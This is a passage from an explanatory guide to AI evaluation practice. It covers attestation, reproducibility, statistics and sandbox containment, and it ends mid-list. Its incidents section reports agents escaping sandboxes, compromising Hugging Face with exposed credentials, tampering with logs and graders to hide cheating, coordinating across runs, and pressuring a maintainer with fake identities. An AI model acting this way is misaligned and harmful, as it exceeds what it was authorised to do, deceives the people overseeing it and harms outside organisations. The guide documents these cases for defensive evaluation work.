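Attestation still requires trust in the company that makes the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on the chip vendor's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from it. A provider's signed receipt is even weaker, because it comes from the party being checked. Mathematical proofs that a model produced a given output would avoid both problems, but they are slow to produce. For the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* cites, the proving time per graphics processor was about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt. The proof also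 covers a version of the model that uses simpler arithmetic, and on long texts its output can differ from the real model's. When the outputs differ, even an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof.

Trusted hardware doesn't solve the problem of missing runs. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, extends the method to checks on secret source code and warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. The certificate means only that "this audit, under this configuration, produced these results", and other audits may have failed. Imamura advises those who rely on the certificates to prescribe the configuration in advance. The hardware also can't correct a flawed test, so if a judge misses half of the successful attacks, it will sign the wrong success rate.

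For a test like the bank's, the fake mail server and the scorer would also have to run inside the trusted environment. Otherwise, the tester could alter the server's replies or the scores before they reached that hardware-protected environment.

### Secrets, personal data and dangerous content

The auditor would like to see every transcript, but the bank may have good reasons to refuse. If the tester filled the inbox with real emails, the log contains customers' personal data. It also contains any password or access key the assistant printed while using a tool. Inspect leaves the addresses of its notification services out of the log because they can contain secrets, but it can't detect every secret that appears in a conversation.

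Logs of successful attacks are also sensitive, because attackers could reuse the jailbreaks and the model's replies may contain dangerous information.

Deleting the sensitive parts of a sealed log changes its hash, so the edited copy no longer matches. One solution is to hash each piece of content separately and build the chain from those hashes. *aiAuthZ* can erase an entry's encrypted content after a set period while keeping the content's hash and the decision it led to. The chain remains valid, and the system records the erasure. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts its entries and lets the owner disclose them one at a time. This would let the bank give the auditor the six successful cases and withhold the other 94.

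Hashes can leak information when the content is short. Anyone with the hash of a six-digit security code can hash each of the million possible codes until one matches. Adding a long random string to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

An auditor who has only hashes can confirm that nobody changed a transcript but can't judge whether the scorer was right. Attested evaluations have the same limitation. Schnabl and colleagues' system keeps the model and the questions secret by publishing only a single overall result. It gives strong evidence of which model and test produced that result, but readers can't trace it to any transcript. If the hardware had certified the bank's original 7%, no outsider could have discovered that the scorer had mistaken a help page for a reset link.

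The bank can reduce the conflict most simply by using invented emails and fake credentials from the start, so that only the attacks are sensitive. It could publish the specification, the score of each case and the hash of the log, and let an auditor read the full transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

### Shared result formats

Every platform has its own log format, so comparing results from different platforms takes a lot of manual work. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format in *Every Eval Ever* and have built a public collection of results that use it. Programs convert logs from Inspect, the Language Model Evaluation Harness and Stanford's HELM benchmark suite into this format. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 overall results.

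Each record covers a single run and includes the source of the result, the model, the settings, what the score means, and who ran the test (the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor). An optional second file holds the individual cases, including an agent's tool calls. One field shows whether a lower score is better. This matters for attack tests, because someone who read the bank's 6% as an accuracy score would think the assistant had failed almost completely.

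Nobody can alter a record once the collection has accepted it. Contributors must publish corrections and retractions separately, so the original remains visible. When two sources disagree, the collection keeps both results. Batzner and colleagues cite the model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU with different test software.

A common format can't supply information that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues measured how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to each of the 31 source formats. The model's name was always present, but the temperature was present only 23% of the time, and the service or software that ran the model only 27%. When every result was weighted equally instead, the service or software was missing or unknown in 98% of results.

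Records of individual cases can reveal errors that an overall score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the scores case by case with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty replies, all scored zero. In the new run, Pythia produced answers but scored poorly. Someone who saw only the overall score of zero would have thought the model was very weak, but the likely cause was a fault in the system that served it. The official records didn't include enough detail about that system to identify the fault.

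## What it takes to repeat a result

A complete log shows how the bank's tester arrived at a figure, but not whether anyone would get the same figure again. Getting it again can mean three different things:

- *Repeating a run* means that the same tester runs the same test with the same configuration. If the attack success rate is 6% on Monday and 11% on Tuesday, something varies that the configuration doesn't control.
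- *Reproducing a result* means that another team obtains it from the same test materials, within a stated tolerance. This also checks whether the materials are complete, because the second team can't use a setting that only the first tester remembers.
- *Confirming a conclusion* means investigating the same question with a different test. Another team might write its own planted emails and build its own mail server, then see whether the assistant is still hard to hijack.

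A result can be repeatable and reproducible and still be wrong. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute fixed two of Inspect's text scorers, which had awarded a perfect score whenever cleaning up the expected answer left nothing to compare. Any team using an affected release would have reproduced the error exactly, while a test with a different scorer might have exposed it. A conclusion can also hold even when a second team measures a different number. If the other team's emails succeed 9% of the time instead of 6%, the assistant still resists most of them.

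### Prompt format and chat template

Biderman and colleagues describe lessons from three years of maintaining the Language Model Evaluation Harness, many of them about formatting. In their most extreme case, they tested GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from 2022, on a set of simple science questions called ARC-Easy. The model scored 72.4% when the prompt contained only the question, but 26.5%, about the same as guessing, when it also listed lettered options. Its outputs showed that it was failing to follow the format. If researchers had used the lettered layout from the start, they might have concluded that the model's training data was worthless.

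Other researchers often couldn't find out which format a paper had used. Many papers described their method by citing an earlier one, whose code might not have been public. Some models were also unavailable. For its first Llama paper, Meta had to copy the scores of two rival models, PaLM and Chinchilla, from their developers' reports.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness keeps each test's settings in a configuration file, so a researcher can report that file and the harness's version number. When a test has several versions, the maintainers favor the procedure that model developers agree on, partly because outsiders often can't rerun those developers' models. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also gives companies with a stake in the scores a lot of influence over how everyone measures them.

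Results from chat models can also vary with the *chat template*, the text that the software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. A model that gets a different template from the one used in its training may ramble or ignore its standing instructions, which can make it look safer or more vulnerable than it is.

A tester who downloads a model can fix both the prompt and the template, and should save the exact text that reaches the model. With a hosted model, the provider usually applies the template on its own servers, so the tester can record only the messages sent. Fixing the wording makes a test repeatable, but to measure how much the wording affects the results, the tester has to run several versions of the prompt and report the spread. The Language Model Evaluation Harness supports this.

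### Sampling

Random sampling of words can change whether a model refuses a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested refusals in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds. On average, the decision flipped between seeds for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. At temperature 1, a single reply agreed with the verdict from repeated samples 90.3% of the time. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt, which is enough to learn how a model usually responds but not to find attacks that rarely work.

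Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation between runs, since the model then always picks its most probable next token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With one agent, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1, but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both temperatures tested.

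A security test should use the same temperature as the product, and the tester can fix this along with the other sampling settings. Fixing the seed is less useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this method brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Measuring how much replies vary requires running each case more than once.

### Batching and hardware

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can get different replies, because computers round numbers. Most language models run in 16-bit formats to save memory. One of these, BF16, keeps only two or three significant digits, so the order in which the computer adds numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, and each sum rounds to the nearest one. Adding 0.0016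 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 therefore still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

A rounding difference can change which token a model chooses when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of the paper's examples, the model chose "know" on one set-up and "have" on another, where the two words had probabilities of 46.64% and 46.65%. The model then predicts every later token from a different text.

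Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors and the *batch size*, the number of prompts processed together. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the set-ups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers make a large difference. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.0 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and to 0.1 points on MATH500.

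Batching also makes hosted models unpredictable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server groups requests from different users, and the size of the batch may change the order in which it adds numbers. A reply can therefore depend on who else is using the service at that moment. Setting a seed doesn't help, because it controls random choices and not the rounding differences caused by adding in a different order.

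A tester who runs the model can fix the processors, batch size, software and number format. Specialized software can also make the arithmetic independent of the batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), such systems have produced identical outputs across repeated runs, though with trade-offs. But if the product runs in BF16 on a busy server, a test in 32-bit arithmetic gives a stable result for a slightly different system. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control or even record these conditions, so they have to measure their effect by repeating the test.

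Small differences can grow when an agent works for many steps. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the agent searched one file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other continued with a plan to check the wider source code, and the agent searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

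Across the twelve set-ups, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied no less at temperature 0. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which can be used to set a tolerance. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, so about 95% of pairs would differ by less than 4.2 points. A second team that scored three points lower would therefore have no reason to suspect a mistake.

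The same variation limits how small an improvement a tester can detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and about 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

### Changes to hosted models

A company can change a hosted model without changing the model's name. The weights, template, standing instructions and safety filters may all differ between January and June. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change. Testers should use these where they can, although they cannot check that the provider has kept the promise.

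The tester can at least record the date and time of each call, the model name the service returned and the provider's identifier for the request. Since 14 October 2026, Inspect has also kept the response headers, the technical details a server sends with its reply.

Repeating the same prompts can reveal some unannounced changes to a model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions an earlier method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. A tester can do something similar by sending a small set of control prompts, each many times, at the start of a project and again before every later test. One different reply proves little, but if the model refused a prompt 19 times out of 20 in January and only 8 times out of 20 in June, something has almost certainly changed, even if the tester can't tell what.

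When comparing two hosted models, it helps to test them over the same period and alternate between them. If the tester runs all of model A's cases in one week and all of model B's in the next, an outage or a new filter in the second week will look like a difference between the models.

### Datasets, judges and the platform itself

The test materials change too. Maintainers correct wrong answers and remove broken cases, so the same benchmark name can refer to different questions. Testers can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the dataset and reporting its hash.

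Testers also need to use the same cases in the same order each time. Since 6 October 2026, Inspect has treated the dataset setting `shuffle=0` as an instruction to shuffle with seed 0. If a tester saves money by running only the first 50 cases, a different order means running different cases.

A judge's verdicts can vary for all the same reasons as a target's replies. *The Instability of Safety* ran one judge at temperature 0 and the other at its provider's default of 1. Testers can keep a judge's instructions and settings constant, and its weights too if they run it themselves. If a hosted judge changes, the tester can score the same saved replies with the old and new judges, so any difference comes from the scoring. Scoring the same replies several times with one judge shows how much its verdicts vary.

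Updates to the platform are easier to overlook. Inspect had eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. The 9 October release came with a warning that some tests' "baselines may shift on rerun". The change affects tests that combine text with images or other media. Before the update, several of Inspect's ready-made solvers could move the text of a prompt behind the images. Inspect now keeps the order the test's author chose. This is an improvement, but it changes the prompt the model receives. If the model's score drops after the update, the tester might wrongly blame the model.

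Another recent bug affected models that run on the tester's own machine through the Hugging Face library. When Inspect handled requests with different settings at the same time, it could generate all the replies with the first request's model and settings. A tester might then have believed that half the replies were generated at temperature 1 when they were all generated at temperature 0, and reading the intended settings wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

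Testers can fix the platform's version by installing exactly the same packages each time, or by saving the whole software environment as a container image. But an old version keeps its bugs, including security flaws, so a sensible compromise is to stay on one version for the length of a project. Before upgrading, testers can run a sample of cases on the old and new versions in the same week to measure how much of any change in the results comes from the software.

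### One model, two harnesses

The largest recent example of variation comes from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's maintainers published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The published figures include several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

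| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, because each is the best result for its harness. When both harnesses run at the same effort level, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one. Effort made little difference to the score on the Provider Adapter harness.

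OpenAI had described the likely cause two months before in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examines the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When two OpenAI researchers kept the reasoning and had the software summarise old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra are consistent with this finding.

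Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter harness gives a better idea of what people can do with Astra, since it uses documented features that any developer can use. A security team estimating what an attacker could do with Astra should therefore not treat 62.7% as an upper limit.

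Neither score confirms that Astra is much better in general ability, because both come from the same set of games. According to The Next Web, Astra scored the same as the model it replaced on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index measures other skills, so this doesn't contradict the ARC-AGI-3 results, but it is a reason not to generalise from them.

### The margin of error

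Even a perfectly controlled test has a margin of error, because it uses a limited number of cases. If a share *p* of *n* independent cases succeed, the *standard error* of that share is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is roughly how far the result typically falls from the true rate when the tester draws a new set of cases each time. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the result gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

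For the difference between two independent results, A and B, the standard errors combine as follows:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose the bank tests two versions of its assistant, each with its own set of 100 planted emails. The attack succeeds in 12 cases against version A and 18 against version B. The standard errors are 3.2 and 3.8 percentage points for the two versions and 5.0 for the difference between them. The 95% interval for the six-point difference is therefore 6 ± 9.9, or about −4 to +16 points. Version B may be much more vulnerable than version A, or slightly less vulnerable.

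With 1,000 cases for each version and the same success rates, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.6 points and the interval narrows to about +3 to +9. Version B is then very probably more vulnerable. Ten times as many cases make the interval only about a third as wide, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

These formulas are approximations that work badly for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that they usually give intervals that are far too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred cases. The intervals can also include negative success rates, which are impossible. With two successes in 100 cases, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, while the Wilson interval, an alternative method for proportions, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. In its guide *Scoring Metrics*,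 the UK AI Security Institute recommends Inspect's Wilson function for results that are either 0 or 1.

The bank can often learn more from the same number of cases by sending the same emails to both versions. Some emails are more persuasive than others, and a *paired* comparison removes much of that variation by using the difference on each email. Suppose that 11 emails work against both versions, one works only against A and seven work only against B. The totals are still 12 and 18, but the standard error of the difference falls from 5.0 points to 2.8, and the interval is about +1 to +11.

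Even so, the comparison now depends on the eight emails for which the two versions gave different results. If each email was equally likely to favour either version, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would happen 7% of the time. This exact calculation is more cautious than the interval and, with so few emails, more reliable.

### Why repeated runs need clustering

The interval of +3 to +9 points requires 1,000 different emails for each version. A tester who has only 100 might run each ten times, count 1,000 results and use *n* = 1,000 in the formula. This is usually a mistake, because ten results from the same email aren't independent.

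Suppose 12 of the emails always work against version A and the other 88 never do. Ten repetitions give 120 successes in 1,000 results, but the last nine repetitions add no information. The correct standard error is still 3.2 points, while the formula with *n* = 1,000 gives 1.0. At the other extreme, if every email had the same 12% chance of working each time, the 1,000 results would be as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Most real tests fall between these extremes.

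The solution is to treat all the results from one email as a *cluster*. The simplest way is to average each email's ten results, then calculate the standard error from the spread of the 100 averages. Inspect does this averaging by default. The Language Model Evaluation Harness uses only the first repetition's score unless the user chooses another rule, so a tester who runs ten repetitions with the default setting gets no benefit from the other nine.

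Repetitions are still useful, up to a point. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from zero to 100%. Answering each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering it four times reduces the variance by half. Repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

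Repetition helps more in paired comparisons. Wang analysed results from many pairs of models and found that the randomness of their replies usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% need to differ by about 12 points before an unpaired comparison of single replies is significant. Pairing the questions and averaging many replies reduces this to between two and four points.

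The bank needs to account for the uncertainty from its choice of emails only if it wants to know how often other emails of the same kind would work. If it just wants to know how often these 100 emails work, it can ignore that uncertainty and repeat the runs.

Different emails generated from the same template also form a cluster, because variations of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems and a small language model. The standard deviation of scores between tests was 2.7 points when each test's 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Part of the gap arises because 100 templates were a large share of the 250 available, so those tests were unusually alike. But the ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both designs, and with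 ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The effect depends on how similar the cases are. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu grouped problems by the software project they came from and found much weaker clustering. Testers should therefore estimate the effect for their own cases. In Inspect, they can label each case with its template and use `stderr(cluster="template")`. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes paired and clustered comparisons using output from the Language Model Evaluation Harness.

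No formula works well with only a handful of clusters. In Qiu's experiment, a method that accounted for the templates still captured the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. Using results from earlier tests to estimate how much templates differ raised this to about 95%. For the bank, the more direct solution is to write more templates and fewer variations of each.

### What to pin and report

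A second team needs at least the items below to reproduce a result and judge whether any difference is larger than chance would explain. To "pin" something means to fix its exact version or value and keep a copy where possible.

| Part of the test | Pin | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Dataset version, selection and order | Number of cases, hash, and number of templates or other groups |
| Prompt | Full text, standing instructions and chat template | Which parts the provider controls |
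| Target | Weights, or a dated version of a hosted model | Model name returned, provider and dates of the run |
| Settings | Temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning effort and limits | Every value, including defaults |
| Harness and platform | Code, package versions and container image | Harness name, and what the model can remember between steps |
| Computing | Processors, number format and batch size, if the tester runs the model | "Unknown" for a hosted model |
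| Attacks | Saved prompts or conversations | For live attacks, the attacker model and its budget |
| Scorer | Code, or the judge's version, instructions and settings | Success rule, and how to treat errors and unfinished cases |
| Repetitions | Number per case and the rule for combining them | Spread between runs |
| Result | Scores for individual cases | Success rate, interval, how it was calculated and what was clustered |

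## Containing the system under test

Many agent tests let a model run commands on a computer that nobody has reviewed, and the tester may have asked the model to behave like an attacker. The same computer, or one connected to it, often holds access keys, the correct answers and the results of earlier runs. A platform that runs agents therefore has to contain them as well as test them. If containment fails, an agent may harm people outside the test or alter the result.

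Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents had acted outside their authorised scope during cybersecurity evaluations, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

### Trust zones

One way to plan a platform is to divide it into zones and decide what may pass between them. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how this works in Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect tests. Hawk treats the *runner*, or harness, as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The runner makes every call to the model. The sandbox has no key for the model provider's service and no address for the gateway to it, so an agent that took over the whole sandbox would find no provider key to steal. Even the runner holds only a short-lived token, and Hawk rejects any test configuration that contains a provider's key.

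The same approach can cover the rest of a platform:

| Zone | What belongs there | What may cross its border |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model or application under test | Messages and tool results in, replies and tool calls out |
| Sandbox | The agent's commands and files, and any fake servers | Commands and files in, output out |
| Harness host | The program that runs the test | Calls to the model, commands to the sandbox, records to the log |
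| Credentials | Keys for models, cloud accounts and storage | Nothing to the sandbox |
| Scorer | Expected answers, hidden tests and checking code | Transcript and final state in, score out |
| Log store | Transcripts, settings and scores | New records from the harness only |
| Network | Internal services and the internet | Traffic to named destinations |

A sandbox contains the effects of a model's commands, but usually not the model, which the harness calls from outside the sandbox.

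The scorer needs its own zone because an agent that can read the expected answer may submit it. METR advises testers to keep any service that holds reference solutions or hidden tests off the network. The runner can still reach that service through the cluster's management interface, which it uses to send commands and read files. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes models that tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by tampering with their message logs or the evaluator's container. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

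In Inspect, many tools run partly in the harness and partly in the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it passes to a special function runs in the sandbox. Suppose the bank's tester writes the `send_mail` tool so that it connects directly to the recipient's mail server. If the model followed the planted email's instruction, the tool would send a message from the harness host to a real address, even if the sandbox had no network connection.

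### Containers and virtual machines

The UK AI Security Institute's sandboxing protocol describes three axes of isolation. Tooling covers what the model may do, including whether it can execute code. Host isolation protects the machine running the sandbox, and network isolation limits which other systems the model can reach. The bank's assistant can only list, read and send mail, so its tooling is already tightly restricted. An agent with a command line can run any program in its sandbox, so the tester has to rely on host and network isolation.

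Most sandboxes are *containers*, which give a group of programs their own files and network settings. However, as Docker notes in describing its product for coding agents, a container shares the host's *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and devices. A flaw in the shared kernel may let a program in a container take over the host. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program inside it would also have to defeat the software that separates the machine from its host.

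Inspect has built-in support for Docker containers, and other packages add support for Kubernetes clusters, cloud services and virtual machines. It also has a `local` sandbox type, which provides no isolation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxes*, `local` uses the same file system as the evaluation, and testers should use it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

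Sandboxes of the same type can differ in strength. At Hawk's standard level, many containers share the host machine's kernel unless the operator has changed the default. The strict level adds either a virtual machine or gVisor, a layer of software between the container and the host's kernel. METR tells testers to check which setting took effect instead of assuming that gVisor is on.

Containers also depend on careful configuration. When the UK AI Security Institute built a benchmark to measure whether agents can break out of containers, it put each container inside a hardened virtual machine. The institute warns Inspect's users not to rely on an ordinary user account to restrict the agent, because a capable model may gain administrator rights within its container. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to support the features it needs, but the tester is responsible for installing security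 updates.

Even a perfect virtual machine protects only what is outside it and unconnected to it. The University of Cambridge's *Using Docker sbx for Claude Code* describes a set-up in which the coding agent runs in a small virtual machine and doesn't ask permission for each command, because the virtual machine is the security boundary. But the set-up also shares the user's project folder with the machine, so the agent can change or delete anything in that folder.

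### Network rules

Inspect turns the network off when it generates the Docker configuration itself. If a tester supplies a configuration file, that file completely replaces Inspect's version, including the network setting, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. A tester who adds a file just to give the container more memory can therefore connect the agent to the internet by accident.

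By default, a Hawk sandbox can reach only the cluster's name service and the other containers in the same test case. At the standard level, tests can request more access. At the strict level, Hawk refuses to run a test that requests internet access unless the person launching the runs has allowed it. The strict level is safer when that person didn't write the test.

A tester can allow a short list of destinations rather than no network or the whole internet. The main weakness is that an agent can send data to an allowed destination, for instance by uploading a file to a public package index. Hawk reduces this risk with a proxy, a program that relays the sandbox's traffic. For hosts on the simplest kind of list, the proxy allows requests that fetch data and blocks nearly all that submit it, so an agent can copy a project from GitHub but can't upload changes to it. METR acknowledges that this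 is only a partial barrier, since an agent can still send data out in the address of a page it requests.

Sandbox restrictions also don't apply to anything outside the sandbox. Turning off a container's network doesn't affect Inspect's web search tool, which works without the sandbox. If the sandbox can reach an internal service that is connected to the internet, the sandbox's safety depends on that service.

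### Tool-call approval and resource limits

A platform can also check each tool call before running it. In Inspect, an *approver*, which may be a person or an automated policy, can allow, reject or modify a call. OpenAI's coding product has a similar feature, in which a second model reviews calls that require elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user. This feature was off during the July evaluations. OpenAI later ran it on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Those runs were already known to be harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless work.

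Human approval is slow. The bank's assistant makes about 23 tool calls per case: one to list the inbox, 21 to read the emails and one to submit its summary. At ten seconds per decision, approving every call in 100 cases would take more than six hours, and a tired reviewer will probably start approving calls without reading them. An approver also sees the request but not all of its consequences. A command may look harmless even when the program it starts is dangerous.

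Approval can distort a result too. If a reviewer blocks the assistant when it tries to forward the reset link, the link never reaches the fake mail server, and the scorer records a failed attack. The bank should let the assistant send anything to the fake server and require approval only for actions that could affect something real. If the bank's product has its own approval step, that step is part of the target and should be tested.

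Resource limits cap the processor time, memory and other resources an agent can use. They stop a runaway program from slowing down other tests or filling a disk, but they do little against deliberate harm, because sending one damaging message takes almost no computing power.

Limits can also remove evidence. By default, Inspect's sandboxes return at most 10 MB of output from a command. If the output is longer, the built-in sandbox types keep only the end and still report success. A scorer that searches a very long printout for the reset link could miss it if it appears near the beginning. The UK AI Security Institute advises testers who need the full output to save it to a file and read that file, because reading an oversized file produces an error, whereas command output is truncated without warning.

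### The incidents of July 2026

Lowenstein Sandler warns that the three disclosures involve materially different control failures, and that treating them as the same would lead to the wrong remedies. The organisations' own reports support this.

In July, agents that OpenAI believed were isolated reached the internet during an evaluation. Each run had its own container, and agents that needed software got it from a shared internal service holding copies of public packages, so that the containers wouldn't have to contact the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. They then used credentials that other people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging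 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May, an internal team saw agents from separate runs leaving each other messages in the shared service, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, added some protections and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later.

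OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

The company now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. It is adding two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that a single flaw shouldn't let an agent out. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services, and building tools to quickly stop every run of a given evaluation.

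Anthropic's models didn't have to break out of their test environments to get online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the access.

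The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it decided that the target was real, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Each model faced a different scenario, so Anthropic is cautious about reading this as a sign of progress.

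Anthropic says checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It plans to expand its continuous monitoring of transcripts and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The developers' misuse filters were off so that the institute could measure the models' full abilities. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

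In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions were connected. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

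Leaks between runs are a measurement problem as well as a security problem, because the results are no longer independent. An agent that solves a task with another agent's notes hasn't shown that it can solve the task alone. Inspect gives each test case its own sandbox, and Hawk blocks traffic between the sandboxes of different cases. But information can still leak between agents through a website or internal service that they can all write to.

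The institute now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests, and monitoring that can block actions during a test. General security monitoring exposed the incident three days after the behaviour began. OpenAI took eleven days to notice suspicious activity after its agents first reached the internet in July. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

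Impossible tasks may have contributed to two of the incidents. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model at OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. At the institute, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. Other agents there misbehaved even with the correct instructions, so better tasks would reduce the risk but not remove it.

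### Security faults in the harness

The harness has to read what the agent produces, and an agent can produce something that causes harm when a program reads it. Inspect's October 2026 releases, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, corrected a series of faults of this kind:

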